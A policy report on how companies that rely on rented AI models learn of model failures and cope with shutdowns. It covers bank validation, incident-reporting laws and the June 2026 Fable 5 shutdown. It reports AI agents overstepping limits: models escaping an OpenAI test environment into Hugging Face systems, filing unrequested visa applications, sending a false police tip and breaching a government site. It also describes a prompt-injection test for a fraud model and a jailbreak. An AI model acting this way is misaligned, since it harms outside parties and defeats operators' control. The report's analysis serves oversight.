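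Next it considers the consequences of a mistake. A wrongly frozen card could leave a customer stranded at a petrol station, and a missed theft could empty an account. Staff can reverse a freeze within minutes, but the bank may never recover stolen money. The system also acts without waiting for a person. These factors all point towards strict controls. Examiners may look closely at systems that release fraud holds, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

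The bank then investigates the supplier. A normal review might cover the company's finances and its protection against hackers but miss problems specific to AI. An existing supplier might add an AI feature to a product that the bank approved years ago, or replace the model inside it, without any change to the contract. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests adding contract terms on changes to the model, incident reports, audit rights and responsibility for losses. The bank also has to ask about its supplier's suppliers. If it buys fraud software from one company and a backup from another, both might rely on the same OpenAI model.

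The next step is validation, an independent check that the model does its job. The bank can't inspect the developer's code, but it has years of payment records and knows which payments turned out to be fraudulent. Suppose it gives the model 100,000 old payments, each from a different card, and 200 of them were fraudulent. The model flags 1,160, including 160 of the fraudulent ones.

It has therefore caught 80% of the fraud, but the other 1,000 flagged payments were honest, so about six out of every seven frozen cards would belong to customers who had done nothing wrong. The bank could freeze cards only at a higher score, which would miss more thefts, or have employees look at the doubtful cases first.

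A language model needs further tests. It may give different answers to the same question, so the bank should run each payment through the model several times. The bank should also check whether a thief could fool the model by hiding an instruction in the payment's description, such as an order to treat the payment as safe. The test records should never have been public, because the developer may have trained the model on public ones.

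If the results are good enough, a senior manager approves the system and takes responsibility for it. The bank adds it to a list of its AI systems, along with the supplier's name and the plan for handling a failure. If an employee checks the system's decisions but has only five seconds to review each frozen card, she will probably click "approve" every time, and the OCC doesn't count that as oversight, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026).

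After launch, the bank has to check that the model still works. Suppose the developer updates it, and it still catches 160 of the 200 fraudulent payments in the bank's test but now flags 2,000 legitimate ones instead of 1,000. A manager who looked only at fraud losses would miss the increase in complaints from innocent customers. Steptoe notes that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes in this way. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover rare but serious failures as well as average performance.

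The bank could run the same test every night. It would then discover the March update within a day, even if the developer said nothing. This answers part of the council's complaint, since a careful deployer can find out a good deal for itself. But the test contains only tricks that thieves have used before, so it won't reveal a weakness to new ones. The bank will learn of such a weakness from the developer or from its losses, which may take weeks to show up because customers often don't check their statements until the end of the month.

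Eventually the bank will need to replace the model. It will then have to repeat the test on the 100,000 payments, choose a new threshold and get the system approved again, because a score of 80 from the new model may mean something quite different from an 80 from the old one. A well-prepared bank will already have done most of this with a second model.

The April guidance does let a bank that urgently needs a model start using it before finishing the validation, if the bank takes precautions such as limiting what the model does or watching it more closely. That permission formally applies to older kinds of model, but the same approach would make sense here. The bank could let the substitute flag payments for staff to review and only later allow it to freeze cards.

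JPMorgan has at least some experience withdrawing a model from its own employees. In June 2026 it blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Anthropic's Claude, as Goldman Sachs had done in April, according to *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026). The block is weak evidence of how JPMorgan would handle suddenly losing Claude everywhere, because the bank made the change itself and in only one location.

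At several points the bank depends on facts that only the developer or another supplier has:

| What the bank needs to know | Why it matters | What the bank can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| What data the developer used for training | The model may work badly for some customers, or may have seen the test already | Test it on private records from many kinds of customer |
| Which weaknesses the developer has found | The bank could guard against them before thieves use them | Look for weaknesses itself, and probably miss some |
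| When the developer changes the model | The bank's validation applies only to the version it tested | Repeat a fixed test every night |
| Which other companies the service relies on | A main system and its backup could fail together | Ask its direct suppliers, who may not know either |
| What happens to the data it sends | The bank has to protect its customers' privacy | Remove names and account numbers first |
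| When the developer will withdraw the model | The bank needs time to test a replacement | Keep a second model ready, at extra cost |

A bank's contract largely determines how much of this information it gets. Developers have good reasons to withhold some of it. Details of the training data could help a competitor, and a list of unfixed weaknesses would help criminals if one of thousands of customers leaked it. A developer could still warn a bank that a certain use had become unsafe without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

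The American Bankers Association has suggested another way to deal with the problem. In October 2025 it asked policymakers to encourage voluntary standards and certification for companies in the AI supply chain, so that banks could properly check what they were buying, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). An independent expert could then examine a model's training and tests confidentially and issue a certificate that banks would rely on, so thousands of them wouldn't have to ask the same questions. But the certificate would describe the model only as it was when examined, so banks would still need to hear about later changes and failures.

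### Shared and conflicting interests

All seven companies remain responsible to their customers or regulators when AI goes wrong in their business, and all would benefit from knowing more about the models they rent. They could easily agree that developers should give notice before changing a model and warn business customers about serious failures.

The companies would find it harder to agree on who counts as a developer. GM and Deere train AI systems and sell them inside their products. If Congress required every developer to report failures to its customers, Deere might have to warn farmers who own its See & Spray machines. GM and Deere might therefore prefer a rule that covers only frontier models. JPMorgan might want a broader rule, since it also buys specialised software from smaller suppliers.

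Some of the members also do business with each other. United flies planes with GE engines, so if GE's inspection tool began to overlook cracked blades, United would want to know immediately. GE might want to confirm the problem before alarming its customers, and an AI developer could give GE a similar reason for waiting to report a fault in a language model.

Differences in how the companies are regulated could also divide them. Bank examiners already ask JPMorgan about AI, and in 2025 it wanted rival non-bank lenders to meet the same standards. A general law based on bank supervision might add little work for JPMorgan, because it already has the staff and procedures. Such a law would be a much greater burden for Deere, which doesn't need federal approval for its weed-spotting software. Deere could reasonably object to doing the same paperwork for a sprayer that occasionally misses a weed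 as a bank does for a system that freezes people's money.

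## Who is told when an AI model fails?

US law doesn't generally require AI developers to warn their business customers when a model fails, as John Bailey, the council's adviser, says. His claim that developers have to report incidents to regulators is weaker, because the laws in force cover only rare and extreme events. Developers don't have to report many of the failures that would hurt a bank, so sending customers copies of the official reports would help them less than he implies.

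### What the White House demanded

Mills reports Bailey's remark about regulators with a link to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), which Axios published on 9 October. Anthropic had just told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing. Officials processed none of them and said the model hadn't hacked the department's systems. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

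These episodes led the task force to demand that developers disclose incidents at once. In its statement, the task force called this "not optional" but named no penalty, cited no statute and didn't define an incident. In an interview eight days later, Clayton treated mandatory reporting as still under consideration, according to MeriTalk. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no federal law clearly required companies to report such episodes. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government will probably comply anyway, but it has a lot of freedom to decide what to report.

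The task force also told Anthropic to provide "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that officials were now requiring AI companies in general to notify affected parties.

In these cases the affected parties were public bodies that received false or unwanted forms from a model. But the statement doesn't entitle a bank that pays to use Anthropic's Claude to a warning unless Claude has done something to the bank itself. Otherwise the bank can read Anthropic's public report, which doesn't name the organisations involved because some of them asked Anthropic not to.

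Notice can come late even when a company reports a failure soon after discovering it. Hoefer recounts that the false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A duty to report immediately on discovery would have saved a week or two at most.

A week after the task force's statement, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Hoefer says the guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and developers can report near misses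 too.

That is much broader than the state laws described below, but reports made through the new channels go to the three agencies. The definition also leaves out cases in which an outsider tricks the model. If a thief fooled a bank's fraud checker by hiding an instruction in a payment's description, the agencies would regard the thief as the main cause, so the failure wouldn't count as a control incident.

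### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the clearest duty to report. The developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

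The definition is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also includes tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), stealing them, or losing control of the model, but only if someone dies or is injured. Finally, it includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

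New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta explain that both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. In California and New York, developers must report to state officials but don't have to tell their customers.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

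The Act also requires developers to give companies that build a model into their own AI systems up-to-date documents about its capabilities and limitations. This could help a European bank that built a model into its own fraud software, because a developer that found a serious weakness would presumably have to update the documents. But the duty isn't designed to alert companies to new problems, and a bank could easily overlook a changed paragraph in a technical manual.

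### The Hugging Face incident

An accident in July 2026 shows how little these duties cover. During an OpenAI security evaluation, the company's models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, reports that Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did. The publication dates don't show when OpenAI learned what had happened or when it contacted Hugging Face.

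OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure to it insufficient and had opened its own investigation by mid-October. Fischer and Presta say it is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident, since the break-in arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

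In California, officials said the incident didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, uses the case to argue that reporting rules should cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the year's incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their models had breached. It also wants developers to share the lessons of an investigation across the industry.

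No US rule required OpenAI to tell its business customers anything. They could read its public account, which was probably enough for many of them, because OpenAI was testing the models at the time and their own service may not have been affected. A bank that kept models on Hugging Face had a more urgent reason to know. It would have depended on Hugging Face for a warning, so a rule requiring developers to tell their own customers might not have covered it.

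The publicity also did some good by prompting other developers to check their own records. They quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. A confidential report to one regulator might not have prompted that search. Affected organisations can't always detect incidents themselves. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* says that some organisations never noticed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had entered their systems that summer.

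### What Congress has proposed

Two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, while the Hugging Face incident was still in the news. They had four co-sponsors from both parties. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026).

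California counts theft of a model or loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone is hurt. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) drops that condition. In its commentary, the Canary Institute interprets this to mean that developers would have to report any escape from a test environment within 72 hours. This interpretation is plausible, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and the institute wants the sponsors to add a definition.

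Incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to state attorneys general who ask for them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The summary mentions no duty to inform customers of an incident. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time they release it. A bank could use that report to choose a model, but the report might not cover a fault that the developer found six months later.

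The incident reports might not help the bank much even if it received them. According to the Canary Institute's commentary, the bill requires them to include only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves other contents to future regulations. The bank could not decide from those facts whether to stop using the model to check payments. It could submit information itself, since the bill's confidential reporting channel would also be open to the public.

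The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced the same month by Representative Ted Lieu, comes closest to including customers among those who are told. It would require companies to report an incident to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. If the secretary then ordered a company to restrict or shut down its model, the company would have to notify its users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them. Users wouldn't be entitled to hear about an incident that led to no order.

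The bill also excludes events during "structured testing", so the Hugging Face break-in might not have counted, though a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left the test environment. The duty to report would cover developers and also any company that sells access to a system built on someone else's frontier model, if it earned at least $500 million a year from that technology. A large integrator could therefore have to report a failure to the government without having to explain it to the bank that bought its software.

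Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would also cover some dangers that haven't yet caused an incident, such as evidence that a model could help attack critical infrastructure. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce. In the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The article mentions protections for sensitive information but doesn't mention notifying customers.

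The Accord is weaker than any of these. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the Accord. The companies promise to develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", but the quoted passages don't commit them to reporting incidents to the government or to customers. PYMNTS reports that the companies also don't have to publish the results of their audits.

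| Instrument | Status | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must business customers be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | No |
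| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State officials | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No, but some must get up-to-date documents about the model |
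| The Accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | No definition in the published extracts | None | Each company's board committee | No |
| Task force statement | Issued October 2026; legal force unclear | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Federal government and affected parties | Only if the incident affects them |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Theft of or tampering with a model; loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 72 hours | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | No such duty in the sponsors' summary |
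| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Resisting shutdown or hiding from monitoring; loss of control; unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security | Only about a government order |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, drafted June 2026 | Evading oversight; theft of a model; certain dangerous capabilities | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | No such duty in published accounts |

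### Would a regulator hear about the bank's problem?

In the earlier example, a developer finds that its model approves a certain kind of forged payment. The developer would have nothing to report under SB 53, because nobody has died, nobody has stolen the model and the model hasn't deceived its developer. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't change that. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer might have to report the failure if losses reached $100 million, but the bank would already know about the problem by then.

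Quite possibly, neither the regulator nor the bank received a warning in this case. If so, a law requiring official reports to be forwarded to customers would leave the bank no better informed.

Some reportable events would matter to the bank. If thieves stole a copy of the model, for example, they could test forged payments on it in private until one passed. The bank would want to know within hours, so that its staff could review more payments by hand. But the council would do better to ask for a separate rule that requires developers to warn customers when a fault makes the model unsafe for the work they use it for. That might include faults that no regulator needs to hear about.

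### Notice rules that already exist

A rule of this type already covers other suppliers to American banks. Since 2022, the three federal bank regulators have required companies that provide certain services to banks to report serious disruptions. The supplier must tell the bank's chosen contact "as soon as possible" when a computer-security incident has materially disrupted or degraded a service for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. The cause can be a hacker or a failed upgrade.

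Suppose a company that processes a bank's payments breaks down at nine in the morning and expects to be offline until three in the afternoon. It has to call the bank as soon as it realises this. The bank, rather than the company, has to estimate the harm to the bank's customers. If the bank decides the disruption is serious enough, it then has 36 hours to tell its regulator. The company's customer, the bank, therefore gets the information first, which is the reverse of the arrangement Bailey complains about.

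The rule may already cover some AI. It applies to services under the Bank Service Company Act, a 1962 law about work that other companies do for banks, such as bookkeeping and processing cheques. A rented model that screens payments might qualify, but one that helps staff write emails seems less likely to. If the bank bought its fraud checker from an integrator, the integrator would have to notify the bank, but it might itself be waiting for news from the developer.

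The bigger problem is that regulators wrote the rule for broken or compromised computer systems. If a model stops answering, the bank can see that something is wrong. But a model that approves forged payments may still answer promptly, so the service appears to be working and the supplier probably has no duty to tell the bank.

Data-protection law has a similar gap. In the EU, a company that handles personal data for another company must tell that company about a data breach without undue delay. If someone stole payment records that a bank had sent to OpenAI, OpenAI would have to tell the bank. The rule doesn't cover a fraud model that makes terrible decisions but leaks no personal data.

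### Contracts

A bank doesn't need to wait for Congress to act if its AI developer agrees to warn it of failures. OpenAI and Anthropic already promise, in their standard data-processing terms, to notify business customers of breaches of the customers' personal data. These terms follow European law fairly closely and have the same limits.

It isn't publicly known whether any developer has also promised to tell customers about a model's faults. Large companies negotiate their own contracts and keep them private, so JPMorgan may have secured terms that a small bank could not. After the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's November bulletin, lawyers advised banks to add terms on incident reports, which suggests that banks can't count on suppliers to offer them. The council's members haven't said publicly that they tried to negotiate such terms and failed. Such a failure would be useful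 evidence, because a developer could otherwise argue that seven very large customers don't need a law to be told about faults.

Warnings are also hard to guarantee by contract when a developer sells access through an integrator, because the developer may not know which banks use its model. Each company in the supply chain would have to promise to pass the warning to the next, and if one contract lacked that clause, the bank would not be told.

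### A customer-notice rule and the case against it

An AI rule could copy the bank rule's named contact and early notice but would need a different trigger. Developers might have to give notice once they had confirmed that a fault made a model unsafe for a use they had advertised or knew to be common. The notice could identify the faulty version, list the tasks to stop and include when to expect more information.

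In the example of the forged payments, the developer confirms the fault on a Monday morning and tells the bank that afternoon not to let the model approve payments without a human check. The bank's staff start reviewing the payments. On Thursday the developer supplies a corrected version, and the bank tests it on old records before relying on the model again. The developer explains the cause a month later, when the details can no longer help a thief.

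The strongest reason for caution is the risk of leaks. Even a notice that doesn't explain the flaw shows thieves where to look. A developer could tell its most exposed customers first and the others after a fix. Microsoft has run a similar programme since 2008, giving trusted security companies details of flaws in its software shortly before it releases the fixes. In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether a leak from the programme had helped hackers attack its SharePoint software, and it later restricted what some Chinese members could receive. Staged notice can work for years despite the risk of leaks, but it would favour large companies like the council's members over small ones, which would be among the last to know.

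Developers might also send too many warnings. Suppose a developer sends 50 a year, each takes a customer's staff four hours to check, and five turn out to matter. Checking the 45 false alarms would take 180 hours, a little over a month of one employee's time. A large bank would gladly spend that time to get five early warnings about its fraud checks. But a shop that uses the same model to write product descriptions would soon stop reading the warnings, so customers should be able to choose which uses they are warned about.

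Developers often prefer to finish investigating before they tell anyone. This prevents some false alarms but can leave people exposed. Fischer and Presta recount that after one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A rule that let developers send a short first notice and correct it later would make early mistakes less damaging.

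Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what a company knew and when, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. A developer that fears being sued over a warning may word it so carefully that the bank can't tell what to do.

GovAI recommends trying out "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection in return for early and honest reports. This would probably produce better warnings, but deployers might object. A bank that lost money because of a faulty model would want to use the developer's notice as evidence to seek compensation, and a broad safe harbour could prevent that. A narrower one might protect a developer that reports promptly from fines while leaving its customers free to sue over the fault.

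Notice of a model's weaknesses would expose deployers to blame too. A bank that doesn't know about a weakness can tell its regulator, or a customer who has lost money, that it had no reason to expect one. After a warning, it can no longer say that, and it will have to explain any delay in switching the model off, even one of a few days. Council members who asked for such warnings would have to act on them, sometimes within hours and before they had a substitute ready.

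## What happens to companies when an AI model is switched off?

In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer in a single evening, and most customers waited almost three weeks to get them back. The documented harm was modest, largely because the models were three days old and Anthropic's earlier ones kept working. A company that had built an essential process around one model and had no replacement ready could suffer much more. Mills reported Bailey's warning that an abrupt shutdown can create new risks. That warning is correct, but the size of those risks depends heavily on how well the company has prepared.

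### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

That Friday, at 5:21pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo.

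Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An American bank with only American staff therefore lost them too, although the order wasn't aimed at it. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration said it feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards. Bove also cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If they asked before sending the letter, Anthropic had some warning that its customers didn't get.

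Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 did little to stop hackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted Fable 5 switched back on, and the government hasn't published its own evidence.

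Anthropic obeyed the order and objected to it on the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people use. The company thought the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models, because nobody can yet make a model that can't be jailbroken. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process.

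### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters typically concern specific buyers, but this one covered every foreigner.

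Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the department cited. One is a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, so it is an odd basis for barring a Canadian programmer. The other is part of a 2018 statute and allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is also doubtful whether using an AI model counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but only if the technology itself is released to that person. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing, which works in a similar way, as a service outside these rules.

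The department could reply that a model's answers let others copy its abilities. A rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

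No court settled the matter before the department lifted the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The lack of a required review is probably the best argument for the council's involvement, because a bank regulator or the Federal Aviation Administration would know far more than the Commerce Department about what might fail when a model is switched off.

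Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued more broadly that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Without such a standard, a company that depends on a model can't easily estimate the chance of losing it.

### What customers lost

Customers mostly lost the newest model and kept the older ones. For example, GitHub suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in its programming assistant, Copilot, on 12 June, but kept all its other Claude models available (GitHub, 2026). Programmers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous leading model, which was somewhat weaker.

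Some companies may have had more trouble, particularly if their software automatically adopted Anthropic's latest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to look for every internal tool that could call either model, including through another supplier. The law firm also warned that companies changing models might need to review how the substitute handles data, whether it has passed their own tests and what they have promised their customers.

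The most detailed claim of harm came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers. It depends on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued partly that a software company that loses the best model for weeks may not catch up with its rivals.

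It is unclear how seriously to take the word "existential". Legion was in business before Fable 5 existed, and Anthropic's older models were still available. Lawyers also have good reason to use strong language when they want a judge to act quickly. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes, so no court tested the claim.

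The order was intended to make computer systems safer, but it also disrupted safety work and took a defensive tool away from people who were using it to protect those systems. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of Mythos 5 weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

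NDTV interviewed several Indian executives about the shutdown. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, called it "an operational shock" for businesses that lost access overnight. None of the executives gave a figure for their losses, and some sell services that could benefit from customers' worries about depending on foreign technology.

None of the council's seven members appears to have reported any harm from the order. Three days is very little time for a large bank or drug company to test a new model and build it into anything important. A similar order against a model that had been in use for a year could do far more damage. Companies are also putting these models into more critical systems. For example, Anthropic has an agreement with DXC Technology, a large IT services company, to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on.

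### How access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, making them the first customers to regain access to a model. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world the next day.

But that applied to people who used Anthropic's own services. Many large companies rent models through cloud providers, as Pfizer does with Amazon. Anthropic promised only to restore Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms "as quickly as possible". Companies that rent a model this way can wait longer for it to return, even after the legal problem is over.

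Fable 5 had also changed. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic found that it stopped the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and sent those to Opus 4.8. A bank that had tested Fable 5 on 11 June would have needed to repeat its tests in July, because some of its requests might now go to a different model.

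### The outages of 3 September 2026

Companies can also lose access to a model without a government order. On the morning of 3 September, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had problems at about the same time.

Claude's errors began at about 9:23am Eastern time and Grok's at 9:30am, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. OpenAI's trouble began at 10:43am. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that all three companies had restored service by 1:07pm and that Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes.

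The faults affected both the public chatbots and the tools businesses use to build models into their own software. Duke University's technology office (2026) warned staff and students that applications relying on OpenAI's models might fail, then added that Claude was also having problems.

OpenAI blamed a routing error for its outage. Nobody has shown that the three companies' problems had a common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence.

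The two episodes suggest different precautions. In June, a company could switch from Fable 5 to an older Claude model, because the order named only two Claude models. In September, several Claude models had errors at once, so an older model from the same developer was a much less reliable backup. A second supplier would have worked in June, but might have failed in September if it was one of the other two affected suppliers. Few companies would have expected two suppliers to fail on the same morning.

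The September outages ended by early afternoon, so a company could have waited them out. After an order like the one in June, it would need to keep working without the model for days or weeks, without knowing when it would return.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The government now has no specific power to shut down dangerous models, and the AI Kill Switch Act would create one. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Moran, the Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act.

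The bill mainly targets developers. Besides the $500 million revenue threshold, the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives sets a threshold for the AI system itself, which must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

JPMorgan would probably fall outside the bill when it gives a rented model to its own staff, since it isn't offering access to anyone else. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expected the high revenue threshold to exclude "the everyday deployer". That protection may not last, because the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year afterwards.

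The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that there had been an incident of the kind developers would have to report, such as a loss of control or very costly damage. Before issuing the order, the secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

The flaw in Fable 5 probably wouldn't have met this test. Researchers had tricked the model into doing something its developer tried to prevent, but it hadn't escaped anyone's control and there was no known damage. The bill also wouldn't limit the Commerce Department's export powers, so even if Congress passed it, the department could send another letter like the one in June.

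Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The secretary could tell a developer to block one account or one pattern of use, end everyone's access, or shut the model down. If criminals were abusing a model through a few accounts, the government could have those accounts blocked, and a bank that used the same model for fraud checks would keep its access.

The bill comes closest to addressing Bailey's concern in its instructions to the department on writing rules. The department would have to consider requiring developers to have less drastic options than a shutdown ready, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

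But the department could consider a backup requirement and then reject it. The instruction to consider one also applies to the general rules, not to individual emergency orders. The secretary could therefore order a full shutdown without checking whether banks or power companies had anything to switch to, as long as the order was proportionate to the incident.

Developers would have to notify users of an order, but the bill sets no minimum warning period before a model is switched off.

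The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. A developer that used the full 48 hours might therefore not get an answer until a week after the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Under the bill, a bank could not appeal an order itself. The bank would have to rely on the developer, which might prefer to cooperate quietly with the government rather than fight for one customer's fraud checks. The bill also doesn't say when an order expires or what a developer must do to have it lifted, which is a serious omission for companies planning how to cope with one.

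A developer that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, compared with a maximum of $2 million a day for other violations. Facing fines that large, a developer would probably switch off its model before disputing the order, even if it thought the order was a mistake.

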